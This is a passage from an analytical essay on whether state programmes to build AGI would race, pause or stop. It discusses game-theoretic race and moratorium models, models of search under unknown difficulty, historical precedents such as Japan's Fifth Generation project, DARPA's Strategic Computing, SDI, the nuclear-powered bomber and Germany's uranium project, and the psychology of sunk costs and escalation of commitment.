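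In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed chance, here called a. In a round without AGI, the countries collect ordinary returns from their AI work. If each country commits to one pace for the whole game, restraint is stable when a country's ordinary returns from holding back exceed its returns from accelerating alone by more than

a / (1 − a) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − R]

With R = 6, the expression in square brackets is 10. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round, holding back must yield at least 10 more per round. This minimum falls to 1.1 if the chance is 10 per cent, and to 0.2 if it is 2 per cent. As AGI becomes less likely, the decision comes to depend mostly on ordinary returns.

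Even when AGI is very remote, the countries will still race if faster development wins them customers or military contracts now. Abraham and colleagues also examine a strategy in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. When AGI is remote enough, this works if joint restraint brings better ordinary returns than joint acceleration and each country can detect when the other accelerates.

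The paper's model keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually and no run of failures should discourage anyone. The paper suggests extending the model by letting the chance vary or allowing for the possibility that AGI never comes. The belief formula shows roughly what would follow. If the countries start out thinking AGI is 50 per cent likely to be feasible, and a feasible AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the first round has a 10 per cent chance of producing it. Once their belief has fallen to 10 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent. A long race without success could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, if both sides had become pessimistic and restraint left them better off in the meantime.

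*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would benefit from a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause and avoid that risk. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely. It also includes the capability gap between the states, the winner's advantage and "technological uncertainty". The paper finds that certainty about the feasibility of superintelligence encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause more attractive.

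The effect is large. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, its equations give these results:

| | Low uncertainty (0.1) | Moderate uncertainty (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a racing state beats a pausing one | 82% | 68% |
| Catastrophe cost above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Catastrophe cost above which a state pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

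But the uncertainty in these equations is about who will win. The two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always gets superintelligence. When uncertainty is greater, luck matters more and racing gives a smaller advantage, so pausing becomes more attractive. The model supports the conclusion that states race harder when they are confident that speed will decide the winner, but it does not cover how they behave when the goal may be impossible.

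Suppose superintelligence is feasible with probability f, and that if it is infeasible, racing and pausing leave a state equally well off. The expected prize and the expected catastrophe are then both multiplied by f, so a state that preferred to race will still prefer to race. Doubt about feasibility changes the decision only if racing costs more than pausing. If racing would bring a net benefit of G when the goal is feasible, and costs k more than pausing either way, the state races when f × G exceeds k. A government that had lost faith in superintelligence would therefore stop to save money, and could do so without changing its view of the danger.

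Roussel and colleagues' equations also show that a leader may pause alone. If one state is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale and uncertainty is low, it prefers to pause whatever its rival does once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 1.4. The follower keeps racing until the harm reaches 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

The real-options argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concerns a later decision, when a state already has an AGI that it could deploy. In ordinary investment theory, the right to wait is valuable because a firm can learn more and avoid an irreversible mistake. Fear of a rival reduces this value. The paper argues that the value may disappear in an AGI race, because a state that waits would also suffer any catastrophe its rival caused.

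Let V now be the value of the AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the cost of a catastrophe and π the chance that deployment is safe. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so a state prefers leading to following whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But leading is better than no deployment at all only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

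With I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100, states deploy once V reaches 20, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 120. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper limit to 220 but leaves the lower limit at 20.

In this model AGI always has some positive value, so the results do not show whether a state should continue research that may never produce it. To extend the argument to such research, suppose both states must pay I before they learn whether AGI is feasible, and that it is feasible with probability f. The catastrophe still cancels out, so fear of it would not restrain the race. Doubt about feasibility can, because it raises the value at which a state prefers to lead to I/(fπ). At f = 0.1, this value rises from 20 to 200.

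The cancellation also requires that the rival will deploy if the state does not. If the rival would give up too, holding back leads to a world without AGI, so the full harm of a catastrophe counts against going first. As in the stopping problem, a state's decision depends heavily on whether it believes its rival will continue.

### Changing the approach instead of stopping

A programme with several possible methods has to decide whether its failures show that the aim is unreachable or only that it chose the wrong method. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) gives AGI as an example, because a researcher may not know which design will work or how large the system must be. In Wu's model, an agent spends resources to think of a new approach, which may be valid or flawed, and then divides its effort among the approaches it has. A valid approach succeeds sooner if the problem is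 easy.

An agent that does not know how hard the problem is should alternate between new approaches and old ones. If it did know, it would work on each approach for a fixed time and never return to it. In one of Wu's numerical examples, the agent works on its first approach until time 1.06 and on its second until 2.12. It then divides its effort between both until 2.25, when it begins a third. The failure of the second approach suggests that the problem is hard, so the failure of the first is weaker evidence against it. A state could therefore be behaving sensibly if it returned to an abandoned method after the replacement had also failed.

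How long the agent keeps looking for new approaches depends on whether a "hard" problem may be impossible or is only slower to solve. Suppose a hard problem is still solvable, and there is an even chance that the problem is hard. Each approach has a 75 per cent chance of being valid, and valid approaches succeed at a rate of 2 per unit of work if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard. After one unit of work on a single approach without success, the agent's belief that the problem is hard rises from 50 to 60 per cent. After five units without success, it is back near 50 per cent. By then the agent is almost certain that the approach was flawed, and failure with a flawed approach is no evidence about the problem's difficulty. The agent therefore becomes willing to try another approach, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

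If "hard" means impossible, every failed approach is evidence that the aim is out of reach. With the same starting numbers, the agent's estimate of the probability that the problem is impossible rises towards 80 per cent after long work on one failed approach, 94 per cent after two and just over 98 per cent after three. The agent stops paying for new ideas after a limited number. In Wu's model it keeps working on the old ones, but only because effort is free. A state that had to pay for chips and staff would stop that work as well.

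Researchers may also change approach less often than their sponsor would like. Wu considers an investor who cannot see what an entrepreneur is working on and rewards success with a share of its value. The entrepreneur bears the full cost of developing new ideas but gets only part of the reward, and so spends too long on each one. A laboratory working for a government could have the same incentive, and its sponsor might then wrongly conclude from the failure of one method that the aim is out of reach.

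*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* allows for many valid approaches. Benkert and Letina (2025), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, suppose that at most one project can succeed, that examining a project settles whether it works, and that the agent starts with the cheapest. If there are 100 equally likely projects and an even chance that one of them works, each has a 0.5 per cent chance at first. After 90 failures, the agent's estimate of the chance that the aim is reachable has fallen to 9 per cent, but the estimate for the next project, as for each of the ten remaining, has risen to 0.9 per cent.

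Benkert and Letina's full model has infinitely many projects, and the cost of examining them rises without limit. Once the agent has begun, it should never stop until it succeeds, so if no project works, the search lasts forever. But the agent's effort falls towards zero as it examines fewer and fewer projects. Benkert and Letina conclude that outsiders who want to end a long search may be underestimating what the researchers have learned from their failures. They recommend tracking how intensively researchers work as well as whether they are still working.

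This result supports a small research group more than a permanent crash programme, because it holds only if the sponsor can cut spending almost to nothing. A national project has fixed costs, such as secure sites and power contracts. Once the expected value of continuing the search falls below those costs, the sponsor does better to close the large programme, even if a few researchers continue elsewhere.

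Changing methods also helps mainly when the capability claim is in doubt. If a programme already has powerful AI but its rivals quickly copy every advance, another design would probably give it only another temporary lead. To keep its lead, it would have to prevent copying, which is a different problem from building better AI.

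## How earlier state programmes with comparable aims ended

Between 1939 and 1993, Germany, the United States and Japan all funded programmes meant to give them a large advantage in weapons or computing, and several ended without reaching their aims. Five of these programmes are useful comparisons for a state AI programme, although none sought to dominate every rival in Bostrom's sense. The US Strategic Defense Initiative came closest, because a perfect shield against nuclear missiles would have removed much of the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate.

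### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with very large numbers of components. MITI wanted the fifth to reason. It founded a research institute, ICOT, with private companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and employed about 100 young engineers.

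Most computer programs list the steps a machine must carry out. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer deduces the answer. For example, given a list of parents and children and a rule that defines a cousin, the computer could find everyone's cousins. Many such deductions can run at the same time, so ICOT designed machines with processors that worked in parallel. The project depended on logic being a good basis for AI and on machines built for logic being worth buying.

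Foreign researchers who evaluated the project thought well of the engineering. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited ICOT with showing that logic could be a single, efficient framework for designing both machines and software, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, gave modest praise for a decade of research, judging the original plan the most valuable part because writing it had brought Japan's leading experts together and given industry a shared view of the future. Some evaluators were close to the project. Evan Tick, who wrote the *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), had been a visiting researcher at ICOT in 1987 and 1988.

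The commercial assumption proved wrong. By 1992 the industry had moved towards cheap general-purpose computers, which improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy a machine built for logic. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the rival American programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) conclude that the project strengthened Japan's computer research but did not put the country ahead of the United States. The American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade.

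MITI let the main project finish, funded two more years of work and closed ICOT in March 1995. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a hobbyist's history, recounts that ICOT's researchers spent those last years adapting their programming language to ordinary Unix computers, and that ICOT gave its software away. Their ideas could therefore still be used without the special hardware.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, deny that the project failed. They argue that MITI never meant it to make Japanese industry more competitive and that its main purpose was basic research to benefit the whole world. On that view, free software and published results would count as success. But they were writing after the commercial disappointment, when a modest aim was easier to defend, and many people abroad had understood the project in 1982 as a bid for leadership.

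### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, started its own programme in 1983. The founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised to combine recent advances in microelectronics, computer science and AI into a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for critical military problems. According to Roland and Shiman, the machines were meant to run ten billion instructions per second and to see, hear, speak and think like a person. They put the total cost at just over $1 billion. Japan's project had helped DARPA win the money because many members of Congress found it more alarming than the Soviet Union.

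To persuade Congress and the armed services, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, tied the research to three products: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for naval commanders. Robert Kahn, who had conceived the programme, wanted to develop the general technology first and then see what it made possible. DARPA never settled the disagreement. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long.

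Under Kahn's plan, better chips would go into faster computers, the computers would run more capable AI, and the AI would control the vehicles and assistants. The AI was the weakest part of this chain. Expert systems are programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists, and researchers hoped to build a general one that they could adapt to many tasks. They made progress on its separate abilities but could not combine them in a single program. Computer vision researchers found no method that reliably turned millions of data points into an understanding of a scene. Speech recognition and language programs did meet or exceed the 1983 goals.

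Cooper had compared the task with large engineering projects such as Apollo, whose spacecraft had more than seven million parts that all had to fit together. Roland and Shiman think planning worked for Apollo because its engineers already had the parts or could get them with enough money. Strategic Computing needed inventions, and its planners could not predict when those would come.

DARPA gave up on machine intelligence without announcing it. Congress cut the budget of its Strategic Computing programme in the mid-1980s, and Stephen Squires, who managed the work on computer design, came to pursue speed for its own sake. His new target was a machine that could perform a trillion operations per second. In 1991 DARPA split its computing office into one for software and one for hardware, and Congress passed a law that set up a high-performance computing programme across several agencies, though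 the law provided no money. Very large scientific calculations replaced machine intelligence as the goal. Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed" when Strategic Computing formally ended on 30 June 1993.

Several of the programme's results outlasted it. DARPA had shown that computers with very many processors could do useful work, although they were hard to program and their best-known maker, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. A service that made chips for university researchers continued, as did research on self-driving vehicles. Roland and Shiman also repeat a claim that DART, a program for planning military transport, contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. If so, the programme produced a military benefit eight years after it began, through an application that was not one of its three original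 products.

Because DARPA commissioned this history, Roland and Shiman saw more records than most outsiders could, though not all they asked for. DARPA later withdrew its funding, so they did not need the agency's approval for their conclusions.

Gwern argues in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, that many of the programme's goals were premature. Self-driving taxis now carry passengers, and computers can hold a spoken conversation. The capability claim was false for a ten-year programme that began in 1983, but much of it would have been true given another 30 or 40 years.

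### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The budget cuts hurt Strategic Computing more because President Ronald Reagan had protected a larger programme from them. On 23 March 1983 he had called on American scientists to develop a system that could destroy ballistic missiles before they reached the United States. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, was to have several layers of defence, some using lasers or particle beams to hit missiles thousands of kilometres away.

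The American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, decided in November 1983 to study these beam weapons. Physics Today reports that the Pentagon's head of research endorsed an independent assessment. The results appeared in 1987 as Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*. The study group included researchers from universities and from two government laboratories, the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories. The group compared what each device had achieved with what defending the whole country would require.

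| Device | Achieved by 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times |
| Excimer laser | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 10,000 times |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times |
| Free-electron laser | Peaks of about 1 megawatt at the wavelength required | 100,000 to 1 million times |

The devices also had to aim precisely, find new targets quickly and distinguish warheads from decoys. All these parts depended on each other, so researchers had to improve them together. Bloembergen and colleagues wrote that there was too little information to decide whether the weapons were possible, and that even in the best circumstances an informed decision would need a decade or more of intensive research.

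They also pointed out that the Soviet Union would respond. It could redesign its missiles, add decoys or attack the weapons in orbit, which might be cheaper and need less technical progress than the defence. SDI therefore faced doubts about both capability and conversion, since a beam weapon that worked in tests might still not stop an opponent who had years to prepare.

Supporters of SDI attacked the study at once. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (1987) objected that it covered only beam weapons but cast doubt on the whole programme, and that it gave too little support for its claims about survival in orbit and the time required. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed ten technical points, which the study's chairmen answered one by one in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*. Heritage's first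 objection has held up best, because the study did not evaluate interceptors that destroy a warhead by colliding with it, and American missile defence came to rely on those.

*The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, a 1987 opinion article in The Scientist, reported that Congress had already cut that year's request for SDI from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion and was likely to cut the next one from $5.4 billion to $3.9 billion or less. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the programme's aim to protection against limited attacks. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organisation running it and gave priority to defence against shorter-range missiles. By then SDI had cost about $30 billion. Its successors kept much of the research and many of the staff, and the United States now has a few dozen ground-based interceptors meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea.

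SDI probably influenced arms negotiations, but there is little evidence that it bankrupted the Soviet Union. Its admirers say that it frightened Soviet leaders into making concessions and spending money they did not have. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's demand that the United States keep SDI in the laboratory prevented a sweeping agreement on nuclear weapons. But the following year he signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles without obtaining any limits on SDI. Soviet scientists had advised that countermeasures would be much cheaper than a matching shield, and the Soviet economy's problems began before Reagan's speech.

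### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The United States tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber long before SDI. A reactor uses so little fuel that an aircraft powered by one could, in principle, stay in the air for days and reach any target in the world without refuelling. Air Force Materiel Command dates the start of the programme to May 1946, when the aircraft company Fairchild received the first study contract. *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the work, says that a 1948 review estimated that success would take 15 to 20 years and $2 billion, though accounts of these figures differ.

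Engineers worked on two designs. In the simpler one, the reactor heated air flowing through it, and the hot air drove the engine. In the other, liquid metal carried the heat from the reactor to the engine. Both needed a reactor hot enough to produce useful thrust, and heavy shielding to protect the crew from radiation.

In March 1955 the Air Force asked for a nuclear-powered bomber that would cruise at about nine-tenths of the speed of sound and make a supersonic dash near its target. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, an audit for Congress, reports that as engineers designed the reactor in detail, they found that available materials limited its performance. The aircraft would therefore be heavier than planned and its dash shorter. In December 1956 the Eisenhower administration cancelled the bomber but continued research on reactors and engines.

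The nuclear-powered bomber seemed further from completion in 1959 than it had in 1955. In 1955 the Air Force wanted it in service in 1963, eight years later. In April 1957 it was aiming for 1966 to 1969, nine to 12 years away. In July 1959 the Pentagon's director of research and engineering thought that no reasonable programme could produce a dependable military aircraft before about 1970, roughly 11 years away. He complained that officials had spent most of about $900 million on shortcuts to an early flight and very little on a high-performance reactor, yet were still at least four years from flying an aircraft that could "just barely fly".

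Between 1953 and 1959 the programme changed direction six times, alternating between basic research and plans for an operational aircraft. GAO thought no effort of this size and complexity could succeed efficiently without more stable objectives. It found $17 million of facilities unused or nearly unused because the plans had changed. But officials often changed the goal because they had learned that the reactor could not yet meet it, so keeping to the 1955 plan for a bomber might only have wasted more money.

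Fear of the Soviet Union helped to keep the nuclear aircraft programme going. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, a congressional subcommittee urged President Eisenhower to support the programme, but in February 1958 he refused to speed it up. On 1 December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber was already flying near Moscow. Time's *Armed Forces* found no confirmation and reported that the Pentagon was sceptical. Nine days after *Aviation Week*'s report, Eisenhower told journalists that there was no reliable evidence of such a flight, according to Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off*.

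The story was false. *Soviet Atomic Bombers* says that American intelligence had identified a new Soviet bomber, code-named Bounder, and could not rule out that its designers meant it to be nuclear-powered. The Soviet Union never considered using it to test a nuclear engine. *1958*, Aviation Week's own retrospective, calls the story the result of an elaborate hoax and says it helped extend American funding for a few more years. The programme in fact lasted only 27 more months, during which the Pentagon refused to approve a flight. The hoax may have delayed the end, but it did not win the programme the larger budget its supporters wanted.

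The Soviet Union also overestimated how close its rival was to a nuclear-powered bomber. From July 1955 to March 1957 the US Air Force flew modified B-36 bombers 47 times to test radiation shielding, carrying a small reactor that did not power the aircraft. The CIA's *Swallow and Caspian Sea* cites a Russian account in which Soviet intelligence took one of these flights for a successful step towards a nuclear-powered bomber. The Soviet Union later flew its own aircraft with a reactor on board, and gave up the idea within a few years.

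In March 1961, two months after taking office, President John F. Kennedy cancelled the American programme to build a nuclear-powered bomber. It had cost about $1.04 billion over 15 years, with the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission each paying roughly half. It had run jet engines on reactor heat in ground tests but had never flown an aircraft on nuclear power or built a prototype. By then intercontinental missiles could reach the same targets without a crew, so even a working bomber would have been much less valuable.

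The Atomic Energy Commission said that the research on heat-resistant materials and shielding had been very valuable to the space programme, but it could not say how much time or money this had saved. Some of the organisation also survived. By June 1962 General Electric had renamed its aircraft reactor department and was proposing a new reactor to the Commission and the Air Force (General Electric, 1962).

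### Germany's uranium project

Germany made the opposite error, abandoning a weapon that another country then built. In September 1939, less than a year after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin, the German army's weapons office took charge of uranium research. By the winter of 1941–42 its physicists knew of two possible explosives: a rare form of uranium, which they would have to separate from the common form, and a new element that a reactor could produce.

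The German army judged that its nuclear project would not produce results in time to affect the war, and in early 1942 it handed the project to civilian control. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who continued to give the work modest support. The immediate aim became a reactor that could produce energy, perhaps for ships, but the researchers never finished one. A mistaken measurement had led them to reject graphite, which American physicists used successfully, in favour of heavy water from Norway, and saboteurs and bombers cut off the supply. The last German reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction but did not reach it. Common estimates put the project's cost at about 8 million Reichsmarks, roughly a thousandth of the $2 billion that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

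The army may still have been right about Germany. The United States had far more money and industry and no enemy bombers to contend with, and it tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. A German crash programme would probably have finished too late as well. But many of the German physicists assumed that if they could not build a bomb during the war, nobody could. Heisenberg, by then a prisoner in England, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. A government that correctly gives up on its own programme may therefore still be wrong about a rival's.

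### Comparing the cases

The costs in this table are in the money of the time.

| Programme | Duration | Cost | Claim that failed | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992, with further work to 1995 | $417 million | Machines built for logic would lead computing | Failure, or completed basic research |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion | Advances in chips, computers and AI would combine into machine intelligence | Redirection to high-performance computing |
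| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1983–1993 | About $30 billion | A shield could stop a large missile attack | Redirection to limited missile defence |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–1961 | $1.04 billion | A reactor could power a useful bomber in time | Failure |
| German uranium project | 1939–1942 for the bomb, to 1945 for the reactor | About 8 million Reichsmarks | None shown false in general, since another state built a bomb | Redirection to a reactor |

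The four peacetime programmes lasted ten to 15 years. None ended because somebody proved its aim impossible. A new president cancelled the aircraft, two administrations reduced the aim of SDI, MITI's timetable ran out, and managers at DARPA gradually moved to other goals. The German army was the only sponsor to drop its main aim early because of a technical forecast, and the only one whose rival later achieved that aim. This shows that a sponsor that stops risks a rival succeeding, but a single case is no reason to distrust technical forecasts.

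In most of these programmes, the capability claim failed first. The exception is the Fifth Generation, which built much of the technology it had planned but lost to a kind of computer that others were improving faster. That resembles a failure of the lead claim. SDI raised the clearest doubts about conversion, because its success depended on how the Soviet Union responded. None of these programmes is a good example of one that built what it planned, kept a long lead over its rivals and still gained no power over them.

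### How far the analogy goes

Five programmes are a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, five failures out of five would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 45 per cent. But they were chosen because they fell short. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years, and Apollo put people on the Moon eight years after Kennedy proposed it. Adding these two makes the success rate two in seven, with a 95 per cent range from about 4 to 71 per cent. Neither figure is a sound basis for forecasting an AI programme, because adding another famous success or failure would change it.

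Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85 per cent of DARPA's projects fail. This is a rough estimate for one agency that deliberately takes large risks, and most of its projects are far smaller than a national AI programme. A government would also put more money and better people into its highest priority than into an ordinary project. The figure suggests that ambitious military research usually disappoints, but it cannot replace an estimate based on the technology.

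Apollo and Strategic Computing suggest that one way to make such an estimate is to ask how many of the necessary parts already exist. The test is imperfect, since the Manhattan Project had to invent a new way of detonating plutonium in the middle of a war and still succeeded, partly by paying for several methods of producing bomb material at once. But it does distinguish AI in 2026 from AI in 1983, when Strategic Computing had no working general reasoning program. Today's developers have general systems that improve from year to year, so building more powerful AI looks more like Apollo than Strategic Computing did.

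A large technical gap is also a weaker objection to AI than it was to lasers. The excimer lasers of 1987 needed to become 10,000 times as powerful, and there was no steady trend to suggest that they would. At the growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, the compute used to train AI grows 10,000-fold in about six years. The trend may not last, and more compute does not guarantee the right abilities, but AI developers have already closed gaps of this size.

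Officials on the nuclear bomber programme could have recorded each year how far away they expected success to be. That interval grew from eight years to about 11 while the money was being spent. If a national AI programme's own forecasts of the time remaining also kept growing, its sponsor would have good reason to doubt the aim, even if every annual report described progress.

AI also has paying customers, whereas the state was the only buyer for the nuclear bomber and SDI's space weapons. Strategic Computing supported several young companies, but two makers of expert systems, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, had to return to their earlier niches, and some observers think DARPA's money kept Thinking Machines away from the market for too long. The leading AI companies, by contrast, already have large and fast-growing revenues. Companies would probably keep developing AI after a government closed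 its programme, so the technology is less likely to end abruptly than the nuclear aircraft was. But their rivals can earn revenue too, so revenue does little to support the claim that one state will stay ahead.

SDI is still the most relevant precedent for the conversion claim. A system meant to find every submarine or stop every missile has to overcome an opponent who can see much of it being built and choose the cheapest way around it. Software sold to willing customers faces no such resistance.

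## Why programmes outlive their premise, and what they are turned to

Governments often continue a programme well past the point set by the earlier stopping rule, when the remaining chance of success no longer justifies another year's cost. The officials who started the work may not want to admit a mistake, the firms and regions that depend on it will lobby for it, and secrecy may keep the bad news from anyone able to act on it. A programme can also continue for good reasons, because it is nearly finished or because its staff and computers have become useful for something else.

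### Responsibility for the first decision

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, studied it with 240 business students who played company executives. Some chose which of two product lines would receive an extra $10 million, while others read that somebody else had chosen. They then all saw five years of results, good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. The students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it turn out badly gave the chosen line more than any other group did.

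It should not have mattered who made the earlier choice, because the new money would earn the same either way. Staw's result suggests that the officials who founded a programme are the wrong people to decide whether it continues. The American nuclear-powered bomber fits this result, since a new president cancelled it two months after taking office.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave Staw's story to Polish speakers and analysed 365 answers, a sample 50 per cent larger than Staw's. People put more money into whichever line was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, but Białek and colleagues left this step out because they thought it would confuse the results by helping people remember the details. The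 sponsors of a national programme have to defend it to a legislature or to colleagues, so the missing step may be the one closest to real politics.

Other work gives Staw some support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a replication database, lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results. Personal responsibility probably keeps some failing projects going, but the effect is too unreliable for predicting what any one government will do.

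One remedy is to let different people make the later decisions. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). Elections sometimes bring in new decision-makers incidentally, but a state with the same leader for 20 years does not get that change.

### Money already spent

People can also keep a project going because of money they have already spent and cannot recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked American students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar but faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10 per cent to finish. Another 60 students read that the company had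 spent nothing so far and could put its last $1 million into such a plane, with the same rival plane already on the market. Only ten of these students would start the project.

This resembles a national AI programme whose claim to a lead has failed, since the plane would work but a rival already has a better one. Past spending also made students more optimistic. In a second version, those whose company had already spent the money gave the finished plane a 41 per cent chance of financial success, against 34 per cent among those starting from nothing. A sponsor that asks its own managers how likely success is may therefore get a sincere but inflated estimate.

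Students in the aircraft example may have had a sensible reason to finish the plane. The first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while the second would get only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and ran the second story again with a price of $10 million, and again ten of 60 students said yes. But the plane now cost ten times as much to complete as it did for the first group. Neither comparison with the first group held both the plane's quality and the remaining cost constant, so some students in that group may have chosen to finish because the plane was good value for the remaining cost.

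Their theatre experiment is cleaner because the ticket office gave discounts at random to people buying season tickets. Those who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average in the first half of the season, compared with 3.3 for those who had paid less. The difference disappeared in the second half. Sunk costs can evidently change real behaviour, but here the effect wore off within a year.

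Pooled studies of escalation provide strong evidence that people are more likely to continue with something when they have already spent more money and time on it. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) found that 23 per cent of people who had worked to earn a lottery ticket refused to swap it for a better one. About a third of that effect came from people's ordinary attachment to things they own. But Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people honoured sunk costs in a hypothetical story and did the reverse when the choice was real. Most of this research uses students and small sums, so it is only weak evidence of how a cabinet would decide on a budget of $100 billion.

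### Secrecy, local interests and vague goals

Even a sponsor with no attachment to a programme needs accurate information about it, and secrecy restricts that information. The people cleared to see a secret programme's results mostly work for it or pay for it. Outside physicists could assess the beam weapons of the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1987 because the Pentagon had supported an independent study. A secret AI programme would have no such reviewers unless its sponsor appointed them. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, adds that appeals to national security help advocates of superintelligence get past objections that would normally slow a project of this size. But secrecy can also make stopping easier, because a government that has promised nothing in public avoids embarrassment when it gives up.

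Suppliers and regions keep public programmes going. In 1981 Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal through Mississippi and Alabama on which it had already spent $1.1 billion. Senators Denton of Alabama and Sasser of Tennessee argued that stopping would waste the money. Arkes and Blumer quote them as examples of the sunk cost effect but allow that they may have had other motives. One obvious possibility is that the canal would benefit their own states. The canal opened a few years later.

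Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to exploit sunk costs by starting construction on new plants before opponents noticed. He expected that by the time they challenged the licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". A national AI programme could do the same with data centres and power stations. Its regional support might be weaker, because a finished data centre employs few people and many towns have fought against having one. Chip and cloud companies with multiyear government contracts would probably lobby harder than the communities that host the buildings.

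It is hard to show that a programme with a vague goal has failed. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, notes that definitions of AGI range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AGI is a clear threshold at all (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Donovan, a supporter of fusion energy, thinks superintelligence compares badly even with fusion, a field known for missed deadlines, because fusion researchers at least know what they are trying to measure. Failure is harder still to show for a vaguer goal such as "leadership", because a government can always argue that it would have fallen further behind without the programme.

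### When continuing is rational

Continuing a programme after bad news is not always escalation. Arkes and Blumer report a criticism by the management researchers Northcraft and Wolf, who compare many supposed cases to waiting for a late bus. Each minute may bring the bus closer, so staying at the stop can be sensible, however long the wait has been.

Suppose a programme is expected to cost 100 and success is worth 300. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the expected value is 150, so the state starts. After it has spent 80, the chance falls to 10 per cent and the expected value to 30. That is too little to justify starting a programme that costs 100, but finishing this one costs only another 20, so the state should finish. An observer who compared the total cost with the likely result would wrongly call this escalation.

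The danger is that the estimate of the remaining cost may be too low. If the managers spend the 20 and then report that they need another 20, the same calculation will again justify paying. A state could follow it correctly every year and spend several times the original budget. It helps to check whether earlier estimates of the remaining cost were accurate, and to ask reviewers with no stake in the programme whether they would take it over today at its remaining cost.

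A small team can also be worth keeping in case it is needed again. If rebuilding the team would cost 15 times as much as keeping it for a year, keeping it is cheaper on average as long as the yearly chance of needing it again is above one in 15.

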